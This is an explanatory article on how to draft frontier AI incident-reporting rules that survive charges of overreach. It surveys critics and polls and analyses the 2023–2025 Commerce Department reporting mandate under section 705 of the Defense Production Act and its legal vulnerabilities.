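# How to design frontier AI reporting rules that withstand charges of overreach

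## What reporting rules are and why critics object to them

Frontier AI reporting rules are laws and regulations that require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models) to give a government or the public information about those models, their risks and safety incidents involving them. Legislators often define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. The European Union's AI Act also imposes reporting duties. In the US Congress, eleven AI bills, one of them with incident-reporting duties, cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none had reached the House floor.

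Opponents often challenge such rules as overreach, arguing in court or in politics that a rule exceeds the authority or proper role of the body that made it. Some reporting rules have survived these challenges and others have not, partly because of how they were drafted.

### One theft, four kinds of rule

Security staff at a hypothetical company, Larkfield, discover that an intruder has copied the weights of its frontier model, the billions of numbers learned in training that make the model work. Whoever holds the copy can run the model on rented hardware, train away its safeguards and pass it on. Larkfield still has its own copy, its service runs as before, and nobody outside the company can tell that anything has happened.

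A reporting rule requires a developer to give information to an authority or the public, but not to get approval before acting. Under such a rule, Larkfield must tell a designated office what it knows by a deadline. Theft of weights is a standard example of a critical safety incident, an event that an AI law requires developers to report. California's law, SB 53, allows 15 days for the report, or 24 hours when the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) gives both timetables. Larkfield can keep serving customers and start training its next model without waiting for an answer.

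Licensing means having to get approval before developing, releasing or exporting something. If Larkfield had needed a licence, it would have had to satisfy an official about the model before release, and it could have lost the licence over the theft.

Mandatory testing requires a developer to examine a model, or to let an outside evaluator or a government laboratory examine it, usually at a set time such as the weeks before release. A test in spring may show that Larkfield's model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, which helps an official judge how serious a theft in summer is, but the official can't learn from the test that the theft happened. If the company must also withhold the model until the result is good, the testing requirement works as a licence, even if it is called something else.

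Larkfield's customers and investors would want to read a public report. So would intruders. The one who broke in would learn that the company had noticed, and others might learn where to look. For sensitive information, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* therefore suggests fuller, non-public reports to trusted third parties. These could be independent evaluators such as METR, or regulators such as California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU AI Office.

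Countries can have one of these arrangements without the others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades national systems, scores disclosure and incident reporting separately. Within incident reporting, it has separate indicators for an official channel, a legal obligation to report and coverage of near misses. Covering near misses matters more than it may seem. If Larkfield's staff had cut the intruder off halfway through the copying, a duty limited to completed thefts would not have applied, even though the next company on the intruder's list would have had good reason to want to know.

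### What a government gains from a report

Officials will learn of a factory explosion even if nobody reports it. The theft of a model file is harder to notice because the original stays where it was. Without a report, officials may learn of it from a newspaper, from the thief's first use of the model, or never. With a prompt report, they can warn other developers that run the same software, ask intelligence services to trace the copy, and tell banks and hospitals what sort of attack to prepare for.

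*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that incident reporting promotes continuous learning, narrows the gap between what industry and government know, and lets regulators and companies coordinate their fixes. The learning depends on pooling reports. If five companies each suffer one odd intrusion, an office with all five reports may find a pattern that would be hard to see from any one of them. Several years of reports also give a legislature evidence for deciding whether stricter rules are necessary or the existing ones are a waste of effort.

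Companies could do all this voluntarily, and some have promised to, but their promises can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's commitment to share information with governments and industry peers at 50% because of its vague language. The company wrote that it "may engage" outside actors, including governments, and would "aim to share relevant information" with authorities if it judged that a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This leaves the judgment to the company, and at Larkfield the people making it would be those with the most to lose from telling anyone.

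A report does not itself give officials the power to order Larkfield to do anything, but other laws may, and the report can then serve as evidence against the company. Aviation regulators faced this problem long ago. NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it runs on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also describes aviation reporting with limited immunity from enforcement, which encourages people to report safety problems without fear of punishment. Much of the criticism of AI reporting rules concerns what the government may do with a report after receiving it.

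### The critics and what each means by an illegitimate rule

Critics' objections conflict, so a drafter who satisfies one group can easily aggravate another. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a national AI law, the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action and reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

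Limited-government groups object to officials exercising power that no legislature granted. They argue that reporting duties seldom stop at informing the government, because officials who receive reports can pressure the companies that send them, and requests for information gradually become requirements for permission. In 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, made this complaint about a nominally voluntary program. The Trump administration had told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish its framework for government reviews of advanced models. Thierer told Semafor that this was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden. Making a reporting program voluntary may therefore do little to protect it from this objection.

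Developers and their trade associations worry about the burdens and risks of reporting. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* identifies risks to a company's security, intellectual property and public image when it discloses how it uses its models internally. Companies also object to the expense of compliance, the risk of lawsuits and the nuisance of answering to many states at once. These critics consider a rule illegitimate when it burdens a company more than safety requires. President Trump made another argument, about competition with China, when he postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026. He said the United States was ahead of everyone and that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead" (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). But not all developers are critics, and Dario Amodei, the chief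 executive of Anthropic, has called for more stringent safeguards.

Open-model developers, who publish their weights for anyone to download, consider a reporting rule illegitimate if only their closed competitors can obey it. Theft matters little to them because they give their models away. After release, they cannot see who runs a model, who has altered it or what went wrong, so a duty to report incidents in use may require information they cannot get. A rule written for closed companies can also leave it unclear whether a small firm that modifies a downloaded model has become a "developer" with duties.

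Civil-liberties groups focus on the people whose data is reported. A report about the misuse of a chatbot may contain a user's name and conversations. If it reaches the police, the government has obtained through a company what it would otherwise have needed a warrant to collect. These groups can accept a report about Larkfield's stolen weights far more easily than one about its customers. Some also object in principle to the state compelling anyone, including a company, to speak.

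State officials mostly defend their own states' reporting rules. They call a federal law illegitimate if it displaces state law (preemption) and puts little in its place. In May 2025, forty state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft revived the dispute on a smaller scale by proposing a three-year preemption, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

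National-security officials have reason to want the information and to limit who else sees it. A public notice or a poorly guarded state database could show a foreign intelligence service which models are worth stealing and how their owners protect them. The decision to keep the 2026 review framework private is consistent with that concern, though the White House did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons. Industry feared that the secrecy would also hurt the program itself, because firms outside the briefing would know too little about it to join.

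Safety advocates complain that the rules are too weak or too secret. After Trump signed an order for voluntary reviews in June 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that lawmakers should make federal review of advanced models "mandatory". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress for the same. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted a law to make "that sort of reporting and monitoring mandatory". All three were speaking of government reviews, which are more demanding than reports, but the same reasoning applies to reports, since a company that may choose when to inform the government will stay silent when it matters most. Advocates also distrust confidential reports because nobody outside the receiving office can check whether officials read or acted on them.

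### Polls on mandatory reporting

Fewer people outside these groups share the charge of overreach. Pollsters ask about testing, publication and regulation in general more often than about incident reports to a government office, so most of their figures are only indirect evidence of opinion on reporting rules.

The closest match to a poll on frontier AI reporting rules is Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 1,202 adults that summer. Respondents read a briefing and arguments on both sides before they answered. The proposal did not concern frontier models, but would require companies to disclose to the government, on request, how they had trained AI that makes decisions about people, in hiring or banking for example. A majority found it convincing that such a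 rule is government overreach and violates companies' right to privacy, but 74% favored the rule, including 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats. Some respondents therefore supported the rule even though they found the overreach argument convincing.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,690 adults how strongly they supported or opposed requiring AI companies to "publicly disclose the results" of safety tests on their most powerful systems. About 55% strongly supported the requirement, 34% supported it, 8% opposed it and 3% strongly opposed it. The question, which appears in full in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), mentioned no drawbacks, and the published answers include no "not sure", so the combined support of 89% is probably an upper limit.

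Advocacy groups get similar results when they ask people to choose between competing policies. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for oversight, polled 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It found that 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Carson's organization, ARI, surveyed 750 Republican voters for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). It found that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards.

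In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | Companies must tell the government on request how they trained decision-making AI | 76% | 77% |
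| Verasight, 2026 | Companies must publish safety-test results | 90% | 88% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if development slows | 88% | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | Government has done too much | 8% | 9% |

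The last row comes closest to counting the people who think the government has already overreached, and they make up fewer than one in ten in either party. The parties differ more in the row above it, where 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats thought the amount of regulation was about right.

None of this has led to federal law. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that in a late-September Quinnipiac University poll, 81% put safety ahead of innovation and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The day before the poll's release, President Trump announced an agreement for the industry to police itself. Broad support among voters does not prevent a minority from suing or a president from preferring a voluntary arrangement.

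### Three tests of legitimacy

People who call a reporting rule legitimate may mean that a court has upheld it, that it has survived a change of government, or that its opponents have come to accept it as fair. A rule can pass one of these tests and fail the others. President Trump revoked the order behind the first federal AI reporting mandate in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the mandate. A different rule may win every court case and last for decades while the companies it covers still consider it unfair and report as little as they can.

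Challengers in American courts have six main grounds of attack:

- Authority: no statute gave the agency or president the power to make the rule, an argument that gains force from the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political weight.
- Procedure: the agency skipped a required step, such as notice and comment, in which it publishes a draft and answers the public's comments before the rule binds anyone.
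- Speech: the rule compels a company to say something, which the First Amendment restricts.
- Search: the rule forces a company to hand over private records or admit inspectors without the safeguards of the Fourth Amendment.
- Property: the rule destroys the value of a trade secret by exposing it, which may count as a taking that requires compensation under the Fifth Amendment.
- Federalism: Congress has regulated something that the Constitution leaves to the states, or a state has regulated something that belongs to Congress.

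A new president can drop a predecessor's policy even if it has no legal flaw. Drafters also can't assume that doubts about regulation will always come from the same party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, under President Biden, it was 70% among Republicans and 54% among Democrats, including those who lean toward each party. By February 2026, under President Trump, it was 61% among Republicans and 74% among Democrats. People seem to trust the regulator more when their own party holds the White House. A rule that requires companies and citizens to trust the officials in office will therefore face new opponents after an election.

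Acceptance by opponents is the hardest of the three to observe. Opponents may stay silent only because a lawsuit would cost too much. Better signs of acceptance are critics voting to renew a rule they could let lapse, companies reporting more than the minimum, or a trade association asking for the same rule elsewhere.

### Four protective features

Drafters have four main devices for meeting these objections in advance.

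A rule has a statutory basis when a legislature has passed an act authorising it. This is the most direct answer to limited-government critics, because the people's representatives have granted the power, and it removes or narrows court challenges to the government's authority to issue the rule. It also makes the rule harder to undo, since a president can revoke an executive order alone, while repealing a federal statute takes a vote of both chambers of Congress. Thierer and Steinhauser want opposite things from AI policy, yet a published statute would meet part of each one's complaint about the 2026 reviews. A statute can still be challenged on speech, search or property grounds, because those limits bind Congress too. Few such statutes exist. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would have required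 developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, but enacting a bill is harder than introducing one.

Narrow scope means that a rule covers few companies and requires only limited information from each. The usual tool is a threshold, a level of computation, revenue, spending or quantity above which the rule applies. Small firms below the threshold have no reason to sue or lobby, and the government can more easily show a judge that the burden fits the danger. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, defend it as narrow in this way. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". The drawback is that a dangerous model may fall below the threshold, particularly as training becomes cheaper.

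Confidentiality limits who may see the reported information. In the United States it usually includes an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. A trade secret that stays inside one office keeps its value, which weakens the property claim, and a foreign spy would have to break into that office to get the information. Confidentiality works best with a use limitation, which restricts what the government may do with the information, such as by banning it from using a report to punish the company that filed it. Larkfield's lawyers will advise a fuller report if it cannot be used against the company. A use limitation can also answer the civil-liberties objection if it keeps users' data away from the police. Safety advocates lose access to the full reports under confidentiality, but a drafter can partly make up for this by publishing totals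 and summaries. The text of the rule has to be public even where the reports are not. Thierer attacked the 2026 review framework because it was unpublished.

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a law on a set day unless the legislature renews it. The rule's defenders must then assemble a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents needing one to remove it. By that time, the defenders should have a record of reports to argue from. Hesitant legislators can vote more comfortably for a three-year rule than for a permanent one. For the same reason, an expiry date can reassure state officials when a federal law suspends their own laws, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft would for three years. The danger is that a legislature busy with other matters may let a useful rule lapse without deciding to.

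## The AI reporting mandate under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

The first federal reporting rule for frontier AI began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 of the order required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on the most capable models they were building or planned to build. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents steer private industry for national defense. Critics argued from the start that the act gave him no power to require these reports. No court ruled on that argument before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, when the permanent version of the rule was still a draft.

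### From a one-off survey to a quarterly duty

The mandate was the main 90-day goal in the order, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, met the deadline by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning models covered by the mandate. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, noted that by July Commerce had published no details of the requirements beyond the order itself and some officials' remarks.

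On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to make the reporting permanent, this time through notice and comment, with comments due by October 11. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), described the January survey as a pilot.

The draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ computational operations and to computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. A cluster running at a full 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. The cluster threshold therefore covered hardware that could train a reportable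 model within weeks.

Executive Order 14110 had set a slightly different test for clusters. The machines had to be in a single data center with links above 100 gigabits per second, according to the definition quoted in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024). BIS tripled the minimum networking speed and dropped the single-data-center requirement. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. BIS left those models to a separate survey.

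Companies could apply a test based on computation more easily than one based on a model's capabilities. The order was aimed at "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A company may not know whether its model fits that description until it has trained and tested it, but it can estimate beforehand how many operations the training will take.

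The first step was only an email to BIS. The detailed reporting came afterwards, in reply to its questions.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of training runs or clusters planned for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 days |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after BIS points it out |
| Answer follow-up questions that clarify earlier answers | 7 days, with extensions on request |
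| Confirm that there is nothing new to report | Each of the seven quarters after a notice |

BIS had to ask about four subjects: training activities and the security around them; who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them; the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm; and other information on safety, reliability or national-security risks. Under the draft, the questions "may not be limited to" these subjects. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) argued that this gave BIS "extremely broad and flexible" powers to gather information. A company that refused to answer could face civil or criminal penalties, but companies did not need BIS's approval to train or release a model.

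The mandate was mainly a way for BIS to learn who was training which models, and its timetable suited planned events better than emergencies. If an intruder had copied Larkfield's weights in early May, the company would not have had to tell BIS that week. The theft might have come up in Larkfield's answers to questions about who held the weights, but BIS would have sent those questions after the July 15 notice, and the company would have had another month to reply.

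The reporting mandate was also small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as the technology advanced, though it could raise the thresholds to slow that growth.

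### What section 705 permits

The legal authority for the reporting mandate was section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Its main sentence authorizes the President to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. He may use these powers "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the act. According to the editorial notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added a sentence in 2003 stating that the authority includes obtaining information "to perform industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base".

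Section 705(d) protects the information companies hand over. In BIS's summary, the government may not publish or pass on the information unless the President finds that "its withholding is contrary to the national defense". BIS promised to treat everything submitted under the AI rule as confidential on these terms. For companies worried about trade secrets, this statutory protection was better than an agency's promise alone, but the President, who had demanded the information, could also decide to release it.

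The draft had no comparable limit on use, and nothing in it would have stopped an official from using Larkfield's answers to start an investigation of the company. BIS planned to rely on the reports for policy decisions about the defense industry, and its surveys often serve other agencies, including the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA.

### Industrial supply and model safety

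One criticism was that the Defense Production Act exists to get things made. Bullock and colleagues cite one opponent's view that the act "is about production… not restriction". Congress passed it in 1950 so that the military could get steel and aircraft parts during a war. Asking whether a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon seems to serve a different purpose.

BIS answered by tying each category of information to military supply. It wrote that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already used AI, and that the government needed to know how many American companies could build advanced models in case it had to encourage more to do so. BIS also needed test results and cybersecurity details because the military could not safely buy a model that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could disable. Its reasoning on misuse was less direct, holding that reports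 of dangerous capabilities would show whether the government should invest in the defense industry to counteract them.

Bullock and colleagues defended the link on broader grounds. Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of "national defense", which now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. They argued that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. They also had a precedent in BIS's 2018 use of section 705 to study the supply chain of the C-17 military transport plane. The resulting report included more than ten pages on manufacturers' spending on physical and cyber security. Presidents of both parties have used other parts of the act for purposes well outside weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis.

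This reply is convincing for security and reliability, which any military buyer would ask about, but weaker for the dangers a model poses to the public. Some of the administration's own statements would also have helped its opponents. When the mandate took effect in January 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar". The press release for the draft rule likewise called the information vital for ensuring that the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". A challenger could have contrasted these remarks with the draft's pages on missile launchers to argue that the defense rationale was an afterthought.

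Some opponents added that the act is for emergencies and that AI was not one. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called the rule an inappropriate use of emergency powers. This is mistaken as a claim about section 705, which does not require the President to declare an emergency, as Bullock and colleagues point out. At most, the information has to bear on national defense as the act defines it. The objection does have a respectable history as a claim about how a government ought to behave in peacetime. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he objected that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

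### A standing duty under a survey power

BIS had mostly used section 705 to survey particular industries, and each survey ended in a report. It surveyed the AI industry in 1994 and finished a study of supply chains for information and communications technology in February 2022. A company answered each survey once, but under the AI rule it would answer questions every quarter for as long as it kept training large models, and the questions could change each time.

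Nothing in the statute's wording rules out a continuing reporting requirement set by general rule. "Reports" and "the keeping of such records" describe continuing duties at least as naturally as one-time duties, and "by regulation" suggests a general rule more than a letter to a few firms. Bullock found nothing in the act to prevent a survey from running continuously. The sentence on industry studies is more ambiguous. The President's authority "includes" such studies, a word that ordinarily introduces one example among others. But a challenger could ask why Congress needed to add the sentence in 2003 if the original power was already as broad as BIS supposed.

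Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI called an indefinite duty "unusual" and thought that such an aggressive peacetime use of section 705 raised "potentially troubling issues relating to executive overreach". They still considered the public arguments against its legality weak. James Baker, a former federal judge, had reached a similar position in 2021, two years before the order. Bullock quotes him as predicting that using section 705 on private AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy", but also as saying that the section "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong".

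The difference between a survey and a standing duty also created a procedural risk. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody can be penalized for ignoring a federal demand for information unless it carries a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews such demands. BIS planned to use its existing approval for surveys of industries and technologies instead of seeking a new number for the AI rule, and wrote that the extra 5,000 hours required no change to that approval's burden estimate. A company could have argued that an approval for separate surveys did not cover a permanent quarterly duty. If a court had agreed, the company could have withheld its answers without penalty until BIS obtained the right approval. BIS could have avoided this argument by requesting a new number.

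### Loper Bright, major questions and the tariff ruling

The remaining objection was that recent Supreme Court decisions require clearer authority than section 705 provides. It draws on two doctrines that work differently.

The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference. For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even when they would have read it differently. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. BIS published its draft rule less than three months after the decision, so it could not expect a court to defer to its view that section 705 authorized a quarterly reporting duty.

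In *Loper Bright*, the Court accepted that a statute may leave a decision to an agency, and gave words such as "appropriate" as examples of how Congress does so. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has that word and adds "in his discretion", so *Loper Bright* does not require Congress to write more clearly. A judge would still have had to decide the limits of that discretion, since the information must serve the enforcement or administration of the Act. Within those limits, the choice of what to ask and how often belongs largely to the President.

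The major questions doctrine is more demanding. When the stakes are high enough for it to apply, the executive branch cannot rely on general or ambiguous wording in a statute. In 2023 the Court relied on the doctrine to strike down President Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion in student loans. The reporting rule's burden of 5,000 hours of paperwork for at most fifteen companies looks trivial by comparison.

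A challenger would have judged the rule by the importance of the industry and by what the reports might lead to, rather than by the small number of hours they required. The challenger could have quoted supporters such as Bullock, who called the rule potentially "the most significant U.S. AI regulation to date" and an important first step in regulating frontier models. The argument would have been that BIS was building the foundation of a regulatory system that Congress had never approved. But courts review the rule in front of them, and section 705 only lets officials collect information. Officials who later wanted to block a model's release would need a different power.

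The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) showed how the Court now reads broad security statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President "regulate … importation" in an emergency. President Trump declared drug trafficking and trade deficits emergencies and used the act to impose tariffs. Small businesses and several states sued, and two lower courts ruled for them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The justices heard the case in November 2025 and ruled six to three on February 20, 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs.

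The six disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied partly on the major questions doctrine. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, quotes his reply to the government's request for an exception, "There is no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes." He added that a connection with foreign affairs did not rule out the doctrine either. Roberts also gave weight to history. Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law* quotes him as writing that "until now no President has read IEEPA to confer such power".

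Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but did not join that part of the opinion, so it is not binding precedent, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney explains. Six justices did agree that the text of IEEPA does not permit tariffs, according to another firm, Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026).

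The ruling came a year too late to affect the AI mandate, but it is the best available evidence of how the same justices would have approached it. It would have helped the critics in part, because an administration could no longer expect leniency from a court when a statute concerned national security, and the phrase "until now no President" would have fitted an indefinite reporting duty quite well. The statutory text would have helped the government more. The six justices would not read tariffs into the word "regulate", but Section 705 explicitly mentions reports, and all six might have ended their analysis there.

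A licensing system would have been harder to defend than the reporting mandate. Bullock and colleagues describe a theoretical route to partial licensing under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. Officials could have reserved scarce AI chips for companies that met BIS's conditions. The paper calls this "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. It would be even harder to defend after the tariff ruling, because the government would be basing control over an entire industry on the general verb "allocate", just as it based the tariffs on a general verb.

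### The comments and the lawsuit that never came

Almost as soon as Biden signed the order, opponents discussed suing. Bullock and colleagues found that Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups had questioned the use of the act and raised the possibility of a legal challenge, and they cite a comment that Utah and nineteen other states filed in February 2024. Nobody had sued by July 2024. Bullock still treated a lawsuit as hypothetical at the end of October, and no known suit followed before the order was revoked.

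The most likely reason is that the critics did not have to report themselves. A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury of its own, and an advocacy group that sends nothing to BIS would have struggled to show one. Bullock concluded that a challenge would probably have to come from one of the leading AI companies. Those companies had already volunteered to share similar information, and their comments on the draft asked for adjustments.

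Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and it asked for more time to answer questions, tighter definitions and secure handling of the information it submitted. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to use it solely to verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Such a limit on use was the main protection missing from the draft. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself.

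Americans for Prosperity Foundation asked BIS to withdraw the rule. Besides its complaint about emergency powers, it argued that indefinite reporting would deter innovation and put proprietary information at risk. Section 705(d) reduces that risk by protecting against publication, but it does not protect against theft from a government computer. BIS took the danger of theft seriously, calling the information "extremely sensitive" in the draft and asking for advice on storing it.

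BIS also faced pressure to expand the rule. Chaudhry, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, welcomed the rule as a first step but wanted companies to report unforeseen model behavior within a week of discovering it, which would have fixed the draft's slowness in emergencies. The institute also wanted raw red-team data, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of large collections of advanced chips, later backed by standards for direct verification. Some of these proposals had practical merit, but together they would have weakened BIS's best defense against a major-questions challenge, which was that the rule demanded so little.

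If one of the companies had sued over a final version of the rule, it would probably have lost on the central issue. Section 705 explicitly covers reports, doesn't require an emergency and gives the President wide discretion, and most of the information had a plausible military use. The company would have had a better chance challenging the borrowed paperwork clearance or the open-ended questions, particularly if BIS had asked about harms with no real connection to defense. Winning on either point would have narrowed or delayed the rule, but BIS could still have asked who was training large models.

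### What the election changed

President Trump ended the mandate without having to win any of these arguments. In July 2024, two months before BIS published its draft, Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked it on the day he took office. Three days later, in a new order, he told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

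A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove than a draft, because an agency normally has to go through notice and comment again to repeal a regulation and must give reasons that a court can review. But BIS was already too late to protect a final rule from the Congressional Review Act. The Act lets a new Congress cancel regulations from the last months of the previous administration by simple majority if the President agrees, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. Republicans won both chambers in November 2024, so if BIS had hurried to finish the rule that winter, Congress might have cancelled it and left the agency's next leaders with less freedom than the unfinished draft did.

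The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction to require AI reporting but left in place the draft rule's two other sources of authority, the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that passed the President's powers under the act to Commerce and other departments. A later president could revive the reporting with a new order, but that order would be just as easy to revoke, as would the AI orders Trump signed in 2026. BIS continued to conduct ordinary surveys. In November 2026, BIS and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to 3D printing in the defense industry. Newsroom America listed the announcement among its stories on the act.

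The critics therefore got the result they wanted through an election rather than a court ruling, so there is no precedent that section 705 excludes AI reporting. The next administration to require such reporting under section 705 will face the same legal arguments and will also have to consider the tariff ruling.

### The act's own expiry date

Even without the revocation, the mandate would have faced a lapse in the Defense Production Act within a year. The act has had a sunset clause from its beginning, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress has sometimes missed the deadline, and the act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

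The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions of the Act that survive a lapse, and Section 705 is not among them. If BIS's rule had been in force in 2025, the quarterly notices due on October 15 would have come due during the lapse, and a company could have questioned whether any law still required it to send one. Section 705 also contains the confidentiality clause, so companies might also have questioned whether anything still protected their earlier reports.

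Congress has since kept the act alive through short extensions:

- In November 2025 it moved the expiry date to January 30, 2026.
- In December 2025 the annual defense bill moved it to September 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports.
- In August 2026 a draft section of a stopgap funding bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), proposed December 11, 2026.

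The stopgap passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and became law on September 2. In October, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration still planned to use the act to increase fuel production. In early December 2026, the act was in force but was due to expire in about a week.

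In these votes, Congress extended the act along with highway funding and veterans' programs, for reasons unrelated to AI. When a reporting rule depends on another statute for its authority, it is subject to that statute's expiry date, but legislators can renew the statute without considering whether the reports have been useful. A sunset clause in a dedicated AI law would at least make them consider that.

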